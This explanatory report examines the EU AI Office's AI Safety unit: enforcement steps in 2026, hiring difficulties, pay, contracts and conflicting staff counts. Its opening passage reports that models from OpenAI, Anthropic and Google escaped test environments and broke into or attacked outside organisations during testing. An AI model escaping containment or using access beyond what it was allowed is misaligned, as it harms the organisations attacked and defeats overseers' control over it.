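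Incidents at AI laboratories provided the first test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

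The Commission responded with a public warning on 11 September. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

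The Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office sent them because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

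On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026: *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both statements can be true, because the Commission can request information, and even evaluate a model, before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine.

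Press coverage attributes these steps to the Commission or the AI Office, not to a particular unit. Judging by the August 2025 notice, AI Safety probably prepared the requests and is now helping to assess the replies. The requests also concern the security and testing of advanced models, which fits the unit's work.

The main legal difficulty is closer to A.2's expertise. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. To argue this, the Commission would need its lawyers to interpret the exemption convincingly and its technical staff to show that the companies' risk assessments were inadequate.

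## Filling the AI Safety unit's posts, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety unit was just over two years old when the AI Office sent its first formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, but it had had a head for less than a year. The Office had found its Lead Scientific Adviser only that summer. Specialists had joined the unit well before the head or the adviser, but fewer than the Commission's critics wanted.

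### Eighteen months without a head

On 13 June 2024, three days before the new structure took effect, Table.Media (2024), citing the news service Contexte, reported that Dragoș Tudorache would head the unit. He was a plausible choice because he had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament. But on 17 June Agence Europe reported that the post was still vacant and that an internal source did not expect an announcement before the summer. No announcement came that summer, and Tudorache did not get the job.

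The vacancy lasted until the end of 2025. On 19 December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Commission had chosen Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. By then the duties of model providers had applied for more than four months. Like Tudorache, Delescluse came from policy rather than AI research, so the unit still depended on its staff and on the future adviser for scientific judgement.

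It is unclear who ran the unit in the meantime. An undated speaker profile on the website of CPDP, a data protection conference, lists Friederike Grosse-Holz as "Lead of AI Safety" at the Office. The Commission does not use that title for a head of unit or an acting head. Grosse-Holz may have led the technical work while Sioli, as director, took the formal decisions, but no public document confirms this.

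### The search for a scientific adviser

The Lead Scientific Adviser's post stayed empty even longer. The Commission looked first among its own officials, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. In autumn 2024 Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, objected to this plan in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a leading AI scientist already. They expected the adviser to influence whom the Office hired, and feared that the Office would struggle to attract good researchers without a respected one at the top.

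They compared the AI Office with the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had recently set up. In under three months, the British institute had gathered staff with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. In a similar time, the American institute had appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. After more than 100 days, the AI Office had filled neither of its two comparable posts.

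The Commission advertised the lead scientific adviser's post in November and December 2024 and received "dozens of applications". The adviser would focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, working closely with the AI Safety unit. The Commission was still looking for someone in spring 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*.

The Commission told Kroet that it would prefer a European as adviser, although EU rules allow the institutions to employ foreigners in certain circumstances. It had cited those rules in 2023 to defend choosing Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after political protests, including from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. That episode gave the Commission a reason to avoid appointing a non-European adviser.

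At the end of July 2026, about 19 months after applications closed, the European Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate. Abate is a professor at Oxford who works on the verification and control of systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification uses mathematics to check that a system will behave as its designers specified. Abate already sat on the AI Act's scientific panel, and ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, lists Abate as representing Italy there.

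The appointment of Abate, a scientist from outside the Commission, met Petropoulos and Reddel's main demand. Their fear about recruitment was only partly right, because the AI Safety unit had attracted several well-qualified researchers before it had a head or an adviser.

### The first specialists

Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the unit's first member of staff, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Simon Möller joined from Google. Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and has a background in biology, which is useful because biological weapons are among the risks the unit assesses.

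The Office recruited in several rounds:

- In March 2024 it invited applications from technology specialists and administrative assistants. Together with a further round in July, this brought in 27 technology specialists, by Transformer's count.
- In December 2024 it looked for legal and policy officers, who could join any of the five units. The announcement, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024), described the March round as still under way nine months after it opened.
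- In August 2025 it advertised the administrative post in AI Safety, with applications due by 15 September.
- In July 2026 it opened the joint call for Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety.

In the latest call, the European Commission lists ten types of technology specialist that the Office wants. Some would test models for dangerous behaviour or study how to protect a model's weights from theft. Others would forecast AI progress, survey its effects on society or track the supply of computing hardware.

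### Obstacles to hiring

Applicants under the July 2026 call must be citizens of an EU country and know two EU languages. The citizenship rule excludes most researchers in the United States and Britain, where the leading laboratories employ many of their staff. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small, and that many move to the United States or to European cities with a larger AI industry than Brussels. The Commission also tries to balance the 27 nationalities, which narrows the choice further, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, thought this was an unwritten political wish rather than a fixed rule.

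Pay is another difficulty. Advertised salaries at the Office ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, and EU staff pay little tax on them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these salaries were good by the standards of almost any other sector. But technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year, and the EU's pay scales give managers little freedom to offer more.

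The contracts are also short. Recruits under the 2026 call start with one year, which the Commission can extend to at most six years in total. The August 2025 post in AI Safety had the same type of contract. These terms may suit a researcher who wants a few years in government, but staff will have to leave the unit, or win another kind of post, just as they have gained experience of long cases. Given the five-year limit on fines, a single case can last for most of those six years.

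Applicants must enter a central database and pass a multiple-choice test and an interview, and neither step guarantees a job. The process takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. The article discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher, but the Commission's description of the March 2024 recruitment round supports the complaint about delay.

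The Commission could address some of these obstacles by advertising earlier and answering applicants faster, but EU staff law sets the pay scales and contract types. The Commission also reserves the right to postpone or stop the 2026 recruitment, depending on negotiations over the 2027 budget and the long-term budget that starts in 2028.

### How many people work there

Published staff numbers vary widely, partly because some count the whole Office and others one or two units.

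- May 2024: the Commission planned for the Office to employ more than 140 people eventually, as the law firm Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* recounts.
- December 2024: the Office had about 85 people, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, according to Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*.
- Spring 2025: it had 100 and aimed for 140 full-time positions by the end of the year, Kroet reported.
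- June 2025: the Commission was aiming for 202 full-time equivalents by the end of the year, according to Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*.
- Autumn 2025: the Office had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 that year, according to Transformer.
- 2026, before August: Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in AI Safety, Agence Europe reported.
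- 28 July 2026: AI Safety had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
- About 30 July 2026: AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance together had 71, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.
- September 2026: AI Safety had about 40, in a New York Times report that Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises.

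The 2024 target of 140 people and the target of 202 that Virkkunen announced a year later, both for the end of 2025, are hard to reconcile. Virkkunen's figure may include people elsewhere in the Commission who work on the Act. If it counts only the Office, which had just over 140 people in 2026, the Commission met the first target but missed the second by about 60.

The numbers for AI Safety differ less. A few people may have left between Virkkunen's reply and the end of July, or the higher count may include trainees or staff on leave. The combined figure of 71 does not show which count is right. It would leave 35 people in Regulation and Compliance if Stan is right, and 30 or fewer if Virkkunen's count was still accurate. AI Safety therefore had roughly 36 to 45 people when the enforcement powers took effect.

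Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office was planning in November 2025 to hire 53 more people. In its financial statement for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council of the EU published with the proposal, the Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time equivalents. But it intended to recruit only 38 of them and redeploy the other 15.

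*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the Office was expanding by 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are almost certainly the same 38 posts that the Commission had requested for supervising AI systems and for an EU-level regulatory sandbox, so the expansion does not add 38 people to evaluate models.

According to the July 2026 call, about 40 contract posts are planned for 2027, mainly in the two enforcement units. Many of these are probably already counted in the 38, since the financial statement also relied mostly on contract agents. If all 40 recruits arrive and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 110.

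### Are there enough?

In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wrote that the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit should have over 200 people between them by the end of 2025, most of them working on the most advanced models. His benchmark was the team that enforces the EU's digital services rules, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 people by the same date. He also complained that the extra staff promised for the AI Act seemed to be spread across the whole Office, including units with other purposes. In July 2026 the two units had just over a third of the number he wanted.

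Voss's criticism continued after enforcement began. In autumn 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and other companies, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. Voss said this despite being an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, puts the current enforcement team at 36 people and reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have called for 160 by 2030. The AI Safety unit alone has 36 people, so the article's figure leaves out Regulation and Compliance. The article is more persuasive when it argues that, with a small staff, the Office will mostly react to complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

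The Commission has responded mainly by citing staff numbers and qualifications. After Anthropic revealed the abilities of its Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. Virkkunen replied that most of the AI Safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helped. In the financial statement, however, the Commission acknowledged that the Office's staff were already fully occupied with the AI Act.

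Critics often point to the UK's AI Security Institute, which started in 2023. In December 2024, Voss put its staff at over 150, five times the number then implementing the AI Act at the Office. By August 2025 it had about 250 people, about 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. In a June 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, the institute still calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

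The institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders deliberately freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy. It has hired Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and at least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025. This is strong evidence that the Office loses staff because of its hiring rules, since both bodies look for the same kind of specialist.

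The comparison is weaker as a measure of how many people the Office needs, because the institute does research and has no AI law to enforce. Companies must evaluate their own models, so the AI Safety unit can spend part of its time checking their work. It can also call on outside testers and the scientific panel. The number of companies is limited too. By mid-September 2025, 27 had signed the code of practice, and not all of them make models with systemic risk.

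But a regulator, unlike a research institute, must also follow legal procedures, answer companies' objections and defend its decisions in court. It also needs enough expertise to notice when a company's evaluation is misleading, which can be as hard as running the evaluation. The Office does not need to match the institute's 250 people, but that does not mean about 40 in AI Safety are enough.

The timing of the new posts is a more immediate problem. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Those six months end in early February 2027. The Commission expects to fill the 40 contract posts during that year, so most of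 the recruits will arrive after then.
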